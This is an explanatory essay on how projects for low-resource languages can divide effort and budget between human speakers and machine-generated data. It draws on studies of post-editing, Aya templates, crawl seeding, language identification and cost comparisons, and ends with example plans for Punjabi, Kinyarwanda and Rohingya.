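*XTREME-UP* (2023), by Sebastian Ruder and colleagues, is a benchmark for 88 under-represented languages. It covers nine tasks, including translation, speech recognition and reading text from images, and limits the training data to roughly what people could produce in eight hours per language. Eight hours of work produces much more data for some tasks than for others. In Bambara, it would produce only about 15 minutes of transcribed speech. A person labelling short texts by emotion would finish 800 in that time, at the rate in Artemova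 and colleagues' budget.

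## People who check, correct and steer automatic data

In the eight hours it takes to transcribe 15 minutes of speech, a Bambara speaker could instead correct machine-translated sentences, write an instruction that software attaches to thousands of texts, or find Bambara websites for a crawler to visit. In each case, software produces the data and the person corrects or steers it. The person's decisions can improve or damage far more text than they could have written themselves.

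### Correcting machine drafts

Post-editing is the translation industry's term for correcting a machine's draft. Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human-Only*, tested it at Google in a comparison of 11 ways to get a translation. The texts were 460 English passages to translate into German and 1,175 Chinese sentences to translate into English. Each starting translation came from a professional, the top system in a 2023 competition (GPT-4 for German), or a middling system. It was then left unedited, edited by a person, or edited by Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Expert raters marked every error and its severity, and a formula turned the marks into points per text, so lower scores are better.

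| Starting translation | Nobody edits | A person edits | Two people edit in turn | A language model edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, professional | 3.79 | 3.53 | 3.70 | 2.76 |
| German, best machine | 3.30 | 2.98 | – | 3.36 |
| German, middling machine | 6.45 | 3.83 | – | 4.02 |
| English, professional | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| English, best machine | 2.22 | 1.87 | – | 1.94 |
| English, middling machine | 3.98 | 2.23 | – | 2.45 |

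Only two methods reached the top group in both language pairs after the researchers allowed for chance. In one, a person corrected the best machine translation, and in the other, a language model corrected a professional's translation. Google keeps its prices confidential, so Liu and colleagues assumed that editing a text costs 60% as much as translating it and that the language model costs next to nothing. On those assumptions, correcting the best machine draft would cost 0.6 times as much as a new professional translation, and having a second professional edit the first one's work would cost 1.6 times as much. A third professional would raise that to 2.2 times, for little or no gain.

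The eleventh method was an older professional translation supplied by the competition. It scored 2.80 in German, better than the new professional translation, but 5.63 in English, worse than any machine translation. The two professional translations from Chinese differed by more than any gain from editing, so the choice of translator can matter more than the choice of method.

These systems are from 2023, and current ones would probably give editors better drafts. The languages tested, German, Chinese and English, are among the highest-resource languages. Editing a machine's draft seems to save less time in low-resource languages, since Hanna's discount for allowing AI is smaller for the rarest languages than for Spanish. If a machine leaves half a Bugis sentence in English, the editor has to translate it anyway and may save no time.

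### Errors that editors leave in place

Poor machine translations waste editors' time, but fluent ones can mislead them. Editors tend to stay close to whatever they saw first, which is called anchoring, and so they leave fluent errors in place. For example, a machine might translate "My water just broke" into Chichewa as "My water pipe has just broken". Because this is a well-formed sentence about an ordinary event, an editor who reads it before the English may think the two match. An odd translation such as "My water has just smashed" would be easier to notice.

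Some of Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with anchoring, though the study was not designed to measure it. If editors repaired everything, the quality of the draft would not affect the final score. In German, the middling drafts scored 3.15 points below the best ones before editing and 0.85 below after people had edited both. For translation into English, the gap shrank from 1.76 to 0.36. Editing therefore removed most of the difference, but roughly a fifth to a quarter of it remained.

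The best German drafts also kept most of their major errors after editing. Editing raised the share of error-free passages from 33.5% to 45.7%, but the share scoring 5 points or worse fell only from 26.5% to 23.3%. The number of major errors fell by 4.3%, compared with 41.3% when people edited the middling drafts. Most major errors were errors of meaning, which are hard to notice in a fluent sentence. Anchoring may not fully explain this, because editors also introduced their own mistakes and made some passages worse.

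People were even less inclined to change another person's work. They edited 35% of the professional German translations and 68% of the best machine ones, although the machine translations had fewer major errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that human editors notice machine mistakes more easily because human mistakes look familiar to them. Gemini also edited machine translations more often than human ones (61% against 51%), but on average it improved only the human ones. These results are a good reason to have people edit machine translations and models edit human ones.

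For a low-resource language, it is safer to let the translator write first and use the model only to suggest changes afterwards. This costs the full price of a translation, and a person should decide on each suggestion, since a model with poor Wolof could replace a correct word with a wrong one. A project that can't afford this can at least estimate how much its editors miss by planting a fluent mistake in 20 of every 400 machine drafts. An editor who fixes only six of the 20 has probably missed most of the machine's own fluent mistakes too.

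Anchoring does particular harm in test data. Liu and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found that an edited translation favours the system that produced the draft. If a project corrects Google Translate's output and uses it as the reference, Google Translate's chrF score will be too high, because the reference still contains many words from that output.

### What Aya's volunteers edited

Singh and colleagues loaded about 1 million machine-translated pairs of requests and answers into the editing tool used by Aya project volunteers. The final dataset included 7,757 edited versions, less than 1% of the pairs.

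| Where the pair came from | Edited pairs in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Other volunteers | 43,641 |
| Existing datasets in templates | 11,013 |
| Machine translation | 7,757 |
| An earlier instruction collection, xP3 | 2,859 |

Two-thirds of the editing therefore improved text that a person had already written. The dataset leaves out pairs that came back almost unchanged, so readers can't tell whether a missing machine translation was good, bad, or never opened. To measure how good its translation system is, a project should record the drafts that editors approve as well as those they change.

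Editing made answers 25% longer on average, and 40% longer when another volunteer had written them. The guidelines called for longer answers because models trained on short answers tend to give short answers. But the instruction applied to good answers as well as thin ones. For example, an editor might add three sentences on the importance of prenatal care to "Call the clinic now", and this would count as an improvement.

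### Templates that turn old datasets into instructions

A template takes a few minutes to write and can produce thousands of examples. Suppose a collection has 20,000 Swahili news stories with headlines. A speaker writes "Write a headline for this story", and software puts that request in front of each story and uses the real headline as the answer. A second template, "Write a news story to go with this headline", makes another 20,000 examples from the same collection.

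Fluent speakers in the Aya project wrote templates like these for existing datasets, though for some non-English datasets they wrote the instructions in English. Earlier multilingual collections had used English or machine-translated instructions, and Singh and colleagues believe theirs was the first broad effort to have speakers write instructions in their own languages. The organisers converted 44 datasets with these templates and used software to translate 19 others into 101 languages. The converted and translated datasets, together with the volunteers' own examples, make up the 513 million pairs in 114 languages.

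People often wrote the answers, but the requests repeat. A model trained on "Write a headline for this story" 20,000 times learns little about the other ways people might ask for one. Many older datasets also have one-word answers, such as "positive" or "negative", and the organisers left those out. A careless template is a more serious problem. If a speaker writes "Summarise this story" for a dataset whose headlines are teasers, 20,000 examples will teach the model that a summary withholds the main fact. Checking a few dozen finished pairs for ten minutes would reveal this before the software makes the rest.

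The project built its tests in the same way. People picked 200 English requests that should make sense in any culture, and software translated them into 101 languages, giving some 20,000 test items. Human editors corrected the translations in only six languages. Choosing requests that work everywhere also excludes requests that only a speaker of Wolof or Tamil would make.

### Telling a crawler where to look

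Common Crawl, the public web archive, starts from a list of seed addresses and follows links outwards, so a site that no seed leads to may never enter the archive. Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) describes an attempt by a laboratory at the University of Pretoria to change the list. In the AfirkaLLM project, which builds models for 40 African languages, 85 contributors in 19 countries chose 700 addresses in 34 languages, or about eight per contributor.

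The next crawl, in late 2025, had 343,000 more African-language pages, and their share of the archive rose to a record 0.057%. Pages in Setswana grew by 279%, in Sango by 259% and in Luganda by 160%. If the 700 addresses caused all of the growth, each one brought in an average of 490 pages for a few minutes of a speaker's time.

They probably didn't cause all of it. Each crawl visits a somewhat different selection of pages, so the count for a small language can jump without any campaign. Other people were also adding seeds, which may have brought in some of the African pages. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Common Crawl, 2025) reports that 67 contributors had supplied more than 4,700 non-English addresses by that September. The very large jumps in Setswana and Sango suggest that something specific happened to those languages, but a modest increase in pages can produce a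 large percentage when the starting number is small.

The project could get closer to an answer by counting new pages on the sites its contributors named and on sites the crawler reached through them. It could also compare the 34 languages with African languages for which nobody supplied addresses. The post includes neither analysis. The total may also miss some growth, because the archive recognises only 28 African languages. If all 34 languages in the campaign were African, at least six could not be counted under their own names.

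The project shortlisted 892,000 pages from the enlarged crawl and kept the 109,062 on which two language identification programs, AfroLID and GlotLID, agreed. Data Science for Social Impact then combined these with African text from existing collections and removed duplicates and very short texts, which left 16.5 million documents. The newly confirmed pages make up less than 1% of these documents. Afrikaans and Swahili together account for about half of the words, and 86 of the 256 languages have fewer than 10,000 tokens each.

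A campaign for Arabic put more human work into each web address. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) describes how the Qatar Computing Research Institute had ten native speakers judge 3,000 websites each over about four months, using 20 articles per site. Expert linguists repeated a tenth of each person's work and flagged it for revision if their judgments matched that person's less than 90% of the time.

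GPT-4o judged the same sites. It accepted 95.7% of those that people had rated as high quality and rejected 93.6% of those that people wanted to discard. It was erratic on the sites in between, rejecting 28.9% of the medium-quality ones but only 23.4% of the low-quality ones. A project with less money could therefore let a model sort the obvious Arabic sites and have Arabic speakers judge only the borderline ones. Common Crawl kept 18,200 sites after removing those that the people or the model had rejected, those that people had rated as low quality, and 801 that no longer seemed to have any Arabic. It had not yet used the remaining sites in a crawl, so their effect is unknown.

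### Testing the programs that sort languages

Developers use language identification programs to find crawled web pages in a given language. If a program labels a Chichewa forum post as English, developers looking for Chichewa text won't find it. To measure such mistakes, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, had more than 80 people read web pages and highlight the parts in their own language. This produced 373,230 labelled lines in 109 languages and varieties, although four of those have only one line each.

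The researchers ran eight identification programs on these lines and on older tests. The table shows F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for five of the programs. Each score covers only the languages that the program supports, so the languages differ from cell to cell.

| Program | Professional translations | Bible text | Web lines from CommonLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 93.0 | 68.6 |
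| fastText | 92.2 | 43.8 | 72.6 |
| OpenLID | 90.4 | 44.6 | 68.0 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 73.8 | 79.3 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 69.8 | 43.5 |

Scores on clean text poorly predict performance on web text. For many small languages, GlotLID was trained almost entirely on the Bible, so its high score on Bible text partly reflects memorization. Alastruey and colleagues' back-translation pipeline set a cut-off for each language based on GlotLID's scores on Bible translations. A program usually gives higher confidence scores to text that resembles its training data, so those cut-offs may well have been too strict for ordinary web pages.

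Even a small error rate is serious when a language is rare. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 pages in Sango among a billion in other languages. On the combined test data, GlotLID wrongly assigned a line to a given African language about 0.02% of the time. At that rate, it would label 200,000 other pages as Sango, and only about one in 200 of the pages labelled Sango would be correct. Whole pages are easier to identify than single lines, so the real share of correct labels should be higher, but the example shows why AfirkaLLM sought a second check on the language labels.

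AfroLID's rate on the same African languages was 0.7%. If the two programs made mistakes independently, requiring them to agree would cut the 200,000 wrong pages to 1,400. In practice, they will often misidentify the same lists of names and scraps of code. Requiring agreement also discards good pages. If each program recognises 70% of the genuine Sango pages, again independently, both recognise only 49%. A speaker could estimate this loss by checking a few hundred of the rejected pages.

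General-purpose chatbots are not yet an obvious replacement for specialised language-identification programs. Data Science for Social Impact says the biggest chatbots score about 24 points lower on CommonLID. In the paper, that gap is between GPT-5 (66.6) and GlotLID (90.6) for African languages in a pool of six tests. Some of the pool is Bible text, which inflates GlotLID's score, and GPT-5 dates from 2025. For 76 mostly larger languages, the gap was under 2 points.

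CommonLID has its own gap because it leaves out text that the programs used to choose its pages all missed. Speakers of a small language could not be expected to read random web pages until one turned up in their language, so Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing identification programs to select pages for them. As a result, some volunteers at the project's online events had almost nothing to label. The test can show that a program mislabels known kinds of Luganda text, but it provides little evidence about kinds that no program has found yet.

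### Choices that no score settles

CommonLID's volunteers sometimes disagreed because a line fitted more than one label. More than one person had labelled about 13% of the lines, and 3.2% of those lines received different labels. Most of the conflicts were between two kinds of Arabic, such as Modern Standard and Egyptian. A short sentence can be correct in both, just as some sentences are correct in both Malay and Indonesian. The researchers kept a copy of the line under each label, since a vote would have selected a single label without making it more accurate.

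Whether to keep Egyptian Arabic lines that are also standard Arabic depends on what the data is for. A developer who wants a chatbot to sound Egyptian should leave them out, because they contain nothing specifically Egyptian, but one who has little Arabic of any kind should keep them. AfirkaLLM keeps Nigerian and Ghanaian varieties of a language apart even if existing collections give them the same label. This keeps the smaller variety from being lost in the larger one, but it leaves each with less text.

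With automatic cleaning, people can make such a choice without noticing. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues removed lines that a program identified as English, but found that the program was wrong too often in Scottish Gaelic, Irish, Southern Sotho, Shona and Nigerian Pidgin, so they exempted those languages. Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English, so without the exemption the filter would have removed good Pidgin and kept the lines that least resemble how many people write it.

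Script is a harder choice because it decides who can read the result. Rohingya, spoken by a people who have mostly fled Myanmar for Bangladesh, has been written in Arabic, Latin and Burmese letters and in Hanifi, a script invented for it in the 1980s. Automatic scores can't be used to choose among them. The same sentence in Latin and in Hanifi letters shares almost no characters, so a perfect translation would get a chrF score close to zero if the reference used the other script. Readers of Rohingya have to say which script they use, and for what.

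People should choose the script before automatic data generation starts, because software can't always convert the text later. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat converted Manipuri text from Bengali script to Meitei Mayek, the text lost distinctions that nobody can recover from the converted version alone.

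## Dividing a budget between people and machines

Once speakers have chosen a script, a project must decide how to divide its budget between people and machines. Their prices differ so much that the choice may seem obvious.

### What the same text costs by each route

According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA's pipeline for Indian languages took a median of 0.335 GPU-hours (hours on one of the processors that run the model) to translate a million tokens of English. It took 0.835 before engineers sped up the software. *Distill or Annotate?* (Kang, Xu and Ritter, 2023) budgeted 3.75 dollars an hour to rent an NVIDIA A100, a common processor at the time. At that price, translating a million tokens costs 1.26 dollars. A newer chip may cost more to rent, but even at 10 dollars an hour the same work would cost 3.35 dollars.

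A million tokens is about 750,000 English words. At Hanna's 19 cents a word, professional translation of that text costs 142,500 dollars, about 113,000 times as much as machine translation. The 1.36 trillion English source tokens for NVIDIA's native-script text in twelve languages would cost about 1.7 million dollars to translate by machine and 193 billion dollars by hand.

Machine translation also tends to cost more in languages that models handle less well, because it has to generate more tokens, which takes more processor time. NVIDIA's Hindi text has about 1.3 tokens for each English token, while its Odia text has 2.9, because the tokenizer splits Odia words into more pieces.

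The figure of 0.335 GPU-hours leaves out quality checks, rewriting and translations that are later discarded. Suppose these extras quadruple the cost to 5 dollars per million tokens, and that setting up a language takes 6,000 dollars' worth of work by engineers and speakers, who choose a translation model, write its instructions and read samples. Both figures are guesses. For the professional route, the table uses 25.3 cents per reviewed word and the earlier estimate of 2,400 dollars for starting on a language.

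| English text to translate | Professionals, with review | Machine, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 words (the size of SmolSent) | $5,400 | $6,000 |
| 34,000 words (the size of MeDLEy) | $11,000 | $6,000 |
| 1 million tokens | $192,000 | $6,000 |
| 1 billion tokens | $190 million | $11,000 |

For a small seed dataset, the machine saves little or no money because almost all of its cost is setup. Under these assumptions, people are cheaper below about 14,000 words. Using professionals to produce pretraining data is not feasible.

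In between, machine-generated text can be the worse purchase even when it costs less per token. NVIDIA's training run for Nemotron 3.5 Super had room for less than 1% as much Indian-language text as the pipeline had generated. In separate experiments on a smaller model, raising the share of Indian-language text above 10% brought diminishing gains. A developer in that position doesn't need another billion cheap tokens, but may benefit greatly from a few hundred questions that a Kannada speaker would really ask. Translators can also supply knowledge that models lack. If no model has learned the Dombe word for "goat", ten million tokens of machine-written Dombe will not contain it, but a translator can write it down in a second.

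### Where the next dollar should go

A project should spend each dollar on human annotation or automatic expansion, whichever adds more quality. The returns on each shrink as spending on it grows, as they did with seed data, so the option that starts ahead loses its lead. Once the project is using both, the best split is where the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of quality. Otherwise, moving a dollar from one to the other would improve the model at no extra cost.

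Here is an illustration with invented curves. Let x be the money for people and y the money for machines, both in thousands of dollars, and let each route add at most 10 points to some quality score:

gain from people = 10x ÷ (x + 20)

gain from machines = 10y ÷ (y + 5)

Spending on people produces half of its maximum gain at 20,000 dollars, and spending on machines does so at 5,000. If x thousand dollars have already gone to people and y thousand to machines, the next thousand adds about 200 ÷ (x + 20)² points if it goes to people and 50 ÷ (y + 5)² if it goes to machines. The two gains are equal when x = 2y − 10.

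| Budget | For machines | For people | Total gain | Gain if machines get everything | Gain if people get everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $5,000 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | 14.0 | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| $110,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.5 |

The first 5,000 dollars go to automatic expansion, and most of the money after that goes to human annotation. An even split of the 50,000 dollars would gain 13.9 points, almost as much as the best split. Slightly wrong proportions reduce the gain very little here, but spending everything on one method would lose about a third of it or more.

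Real curves are harder to work with because the two routes affect each other. Seed data can train the back-translation system, so spending on people also improves the machine-made data. If no model can write the language at all, the machine's curve is flat until people have made some data, so the first dollars should go to people. A project can estimate its own curves by training on half of a small purchase of data and then on all of it, though a one-point difference between two runs may be chance. Where speakers are scarcer than money, the project should compare gains per hour of a speaker's time instead of per dollar.

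### Buying labels or training a teacher

Working in English, Kang and colleagues compared two ways to spend the same budget on training T5-Small, a model with 60 million parameters, to do one task well. Both started from a set of human labels. The first was to buy more labels and train the small model on all of them. The second, called distillation, was to rent processors and train an 11-billion-parameter version of the model on the existing labels, then use it as a teacher. The small model learned from the probabilities the teacher gave each possible answer on unlabelled text.

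Labels cost 13 to 37 cents each, depending on the task. The table gives some of the results. Scores are comparable only within the same task.

| Task | Labels at the start | Extra money | Score after buying labels | Score after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking terms in laboratory instructions | 1,000 | $100 | 50.0 | 71.1 |
| The same | 5,000 | $100 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| The same | 5,000 | $500 | 69.3 | 72.5 |
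| Checking facts | 1,000 | $100 | 49.7 | 71.6 |
| Writing paraphrases | 10,000 | $100 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| Writing paraphrases | 10,000 | $300 | 68.7 | 74.0 |

Distillation beat human labeling in almost every comparison. It lost when training the teacher used up most of the extra money and left little for teaching the student. In the second row, for instance, the teacher could label only about 7,000 texts. With a very large budget, human labels eventually did better in four of the six tasks. On fact-checking, they needed $1,032 to match what distillation achieved with $101, but with $12,899 they scored 76.9 against distillation's 74.2.

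Kang and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to label text directly. For the laboratory instructions, this cost 4.6 cents a label instead of 26, but the small model still learned less from 200 dollars of these labels than from 200 dollars of distillation. The teacher was much smaller than GPT-3.5 but had been trained on human labels for exactly this task.

These results are from 2023, and teacher models have become much better since. The results may not carry over to a low-resource language, because the teacher could already handle English and the researchers had as much unlabelled English text as they wanted. A Tigrinya project may have neither a capable teacher nor enough unlabelled text. The comparison also left out engineers' pay, which matters more to a small community group than to a university.

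Later multilingual experiments mostly hold the amount of data constant instead of the cost. Chen and colleagues, for example, compared equal numbers of native and translated instructions, although the same money would have bought thousands of times as many translated ones. It is doubtful that the extra translations would help, since a larger set of teacher-written examples added almost nothing in Miranda and colleagues' Tagalog experiment. A good test for a low-resource language would be to give two teams $50,000 each, one to pay writers and the other to generate data by machine and have speakers check it, and then compare the resulting models.

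### Correcting an average with a few human labels

Human labels can also add a lot to machine labels when a project wants to measure something. Suppose a model has judged 20,000 Hausa chatbot answers and marked 48% of them unsafe. The project doesn't trust this figure because model judges tend to be too generous in small languages. It has a Hausa speaker label 200 randomly chosen answers without seeing the model's verdicts. The speaker finds 16 unsafe answers that the model had passed, and passes 4 that the model had marked unsafe.

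estimate = machine average + average human-minus-machine difference on the checked sample

The difference is (16 − 4) ÷ 200, or 6 percentage points, so the estimate is 54%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The 20,000 machine labels give a steady average, and the 200 human labels measure how far off it is.

The gain depends on how often the speaker and the model disagree. If half of the answers are unsafe, a single human label has a variance (a measure of spread) of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the model's errors go equally in both directions, the variance of the human-minus-machine difference equals the rate of disagreement. With very many machine labels, the project's estimate is therefore as precise as if it had 0.25 ÷ (rate of disagreement) times as many human labels.

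| Disagreement | 200 human labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 500 |
| 25% | 200 |
| 40% | 125 |

If human and machine labels disagree on 10% of items, the project pays for 200 human labels and gets the precision of 500. At 25% disagreement the machine labels add nothing, and above that they make the estimate worse. A refined version of the method gives unreliable machine labels less weight. At 25% disagreement it would count them at half weight, which gives the 200 human labels the precision of about 267.

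The gain is smaller for rare events. If 2% of answers are unsafe, the human labels alone have a variance of about 0.02, so a judge that disagrees with the speaker more than 2% of the time does not help. The speaker must also check a random sample of answers, because checking only those that are difficult for the judge makes the correction too large. A correction measured in Hausa cannot be used to estimate the same judge's mistakes in Swahili.

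The method corrects the average but leaves the individual labels unchanged. The speaker has not checked the other 19,800 answers, so nobody knows which ones the model got wrong, and a safety classifier trained on those labels would still learn the mistakes. The method helps training only indirectly. A project can use it to find out which of two translation systems makes fewer errors, or whether its filter is working, and then decide how to spend its money.

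### Four questions about a language

A project can't tell whether its spending is working without a test set. The Open Language Data Initiative's *Getting Started* advises people who want machine translation for their language to make one first, and recommends FLORES+, the continuation of FLORES-200, to newcomers. A set the size of FLORES-200, about 63,000 words, would cost about 16,000 dollars at 25.3 cents a word. That is a large part of a small budget, but a few hundred sentences are enough to start. Most of the remaining budget decisions depend on four questions.

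| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is there text that people wrote in the language? | Clean it, pretrain on it and back-translate it | Record speech, scan books, and give crawlers web addresses |
| Does an existing model understand the language? | Let the model translate out of it; let it write only if speakers approve samples | Buy seed data before any machine data |
| Can the project reach speakers and pay them? | Pay for seed data, then for whatever adds most per dollar | Save the few available hours for a test set and for checking samples |
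| Is the content local or safety-critical? | Have people write it and check it, whatever the machine's price | Let machines produce most of it |

A web archive is a poor guide to whether a language has any text. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, as Data Science for Social Impact notes, and Common Crawl recognises very few of them, so a language can have a newspaper and still appear to have no text.

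A project should test reading and writing separately, since models understand many languages that they can't write. Even the system that Alastruey and colleagues built to translate many languages gives useful results from 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200. Back-translation suits a model that can read a language but not write it, because the model only has to write English.

The last question can outweigh the others. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, gives the example of a Rwandan mother who is most comfortable in Kinyarwanda but uses French words when she talks about health. Text machine-translated from English will not contain this mixture. The think tank argues that, because money is limited, funders should collect data that makes useful services possible for many people, rather than adding languages just to increase the number covered.

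### Punjabi, Kinyarwanda and Rohingya

Punjabi has text and models that can write it, and NVIDIA has generated 263 billion tokens of it in Gurmukhi, the script used in India. In the earlier Punjabi experiment, adding machine-generated data had already stopped improving results much. More translation is therefore a poor use of money, and people should get nearly all of the next budget, for local questions and for tests that don't come from English. NVIDIA's collection also has Punjabi in Latin letters, but Punjabi speakers in Pakistan, who outnumber those in India, use Shahmukhi, a form of the Arabic script. A project that wants to serve them could convert some of the existing text with software and pay speakers to find the errors this introduces.

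Kinyarwanda is in the middle. It has news sites and a Bible, NLLB-200 translates it, and FLORES-200 already includes it, so a project doesn't need to pay for a general test. A project with 50,000 dollars to build a health assistant could spend 6,000 on cleaning and back-translating the existing text, leaving 44,000 for people. If writing a health question and having a nurse check the answer takes half an hour, at 20 dollars an hour, the 44,000 buys 4,400 pairs. The project should keep several hundred of them out of training as a test. Writers should use French words where mothers would, and the guidelines should tell editors to leave them in.

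Rohingya needs a different plan. Kemp, Castillejo and colleagues, in *How human input can help NLP research meet real-world needs in emergencies*, estimate that 1.8 to 2.8 million people speak it. They work for CLEAR Global and are interested in voice technology because it could reach people who now can't get help because of language or literacy barriers. In their view, no automatic benchmark can establish whether a system serves the right variety of the language, works for women as well as men, or writes in a script that people read. They list how best to use a community's limited time as an open research question.

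A Rohingya project has no reason to begin by generating data by machine, because there is little text, no agreed script and the use is for emergencies. It should ask speakers about variety and script, then record women and men of different ages and transcribe a small part of the recordings. If transcription takes as long as it did in Bambara and pays the same 8.75 dollars an hour, transcribing 50 hours of audio would cost 13,000 to 16,000 dollars. Part of the transcribed audio would be the test set, and the rest could be examples for a speech model like Meta's, which can learn a new language from a few recordings. Machine translation into Rohingya can wait until speakers have judged samples safe to use, and a person should check any emergency message before it goes out.

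### The Minimum Viable Dataset report

In *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which works on language inclusion online, summarizes its July 2026 report on what a language needs to be included in AI. The report helps communities find out how well AI represents their language, which data different tools need, and what to do next. The report's main message is that translation isn't the same as representation, and that a language needs technical readiness, cultural content and community control together.

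The working group set out to define tiers of data tied to uses, rather than the single amount for every language that the name suggests. CODI's *Towards an equitable cultural and linguistic representation and participation* lists this among its aims. According to *CODI MVD WG Meeting#14 minutes* (Vergnolle, 2026), members planned during the drafting to align a technical readiness index with a scale of language proficiency, which rates what a person can do in a language. Tying tiers to uses makes sense because a search engine, a translator and a medical chatbot need very different data. It also fits the four questions better than a fixed number of sentence pairs would.

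CODI's *Language Infrastructure Framework* starts with whether devices can display a script and whether people can type it, because data is no use until they can. If Rohingya speakers can't easily type the script they prefer, a text chatbot will not reach them however good its training data is, which is another reason to start with speech.

The four questions and CODI's framework differ most in who decides. The questions assume a developer who wants the best model for a given budget, while CODI's framework starts from what a community wants, including whether to share its data and who will control it. The community's answers can rule out the most efficient plan. CODI has also joined the Gates Foundation's commitment and calls on its technology companies to test their systems in low-resource languages. For Rohingya speakers, consent is also a matter of safety because recordings can identify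 members of a persecuted minority. Speakers should know who will hold the recordings before any are made.
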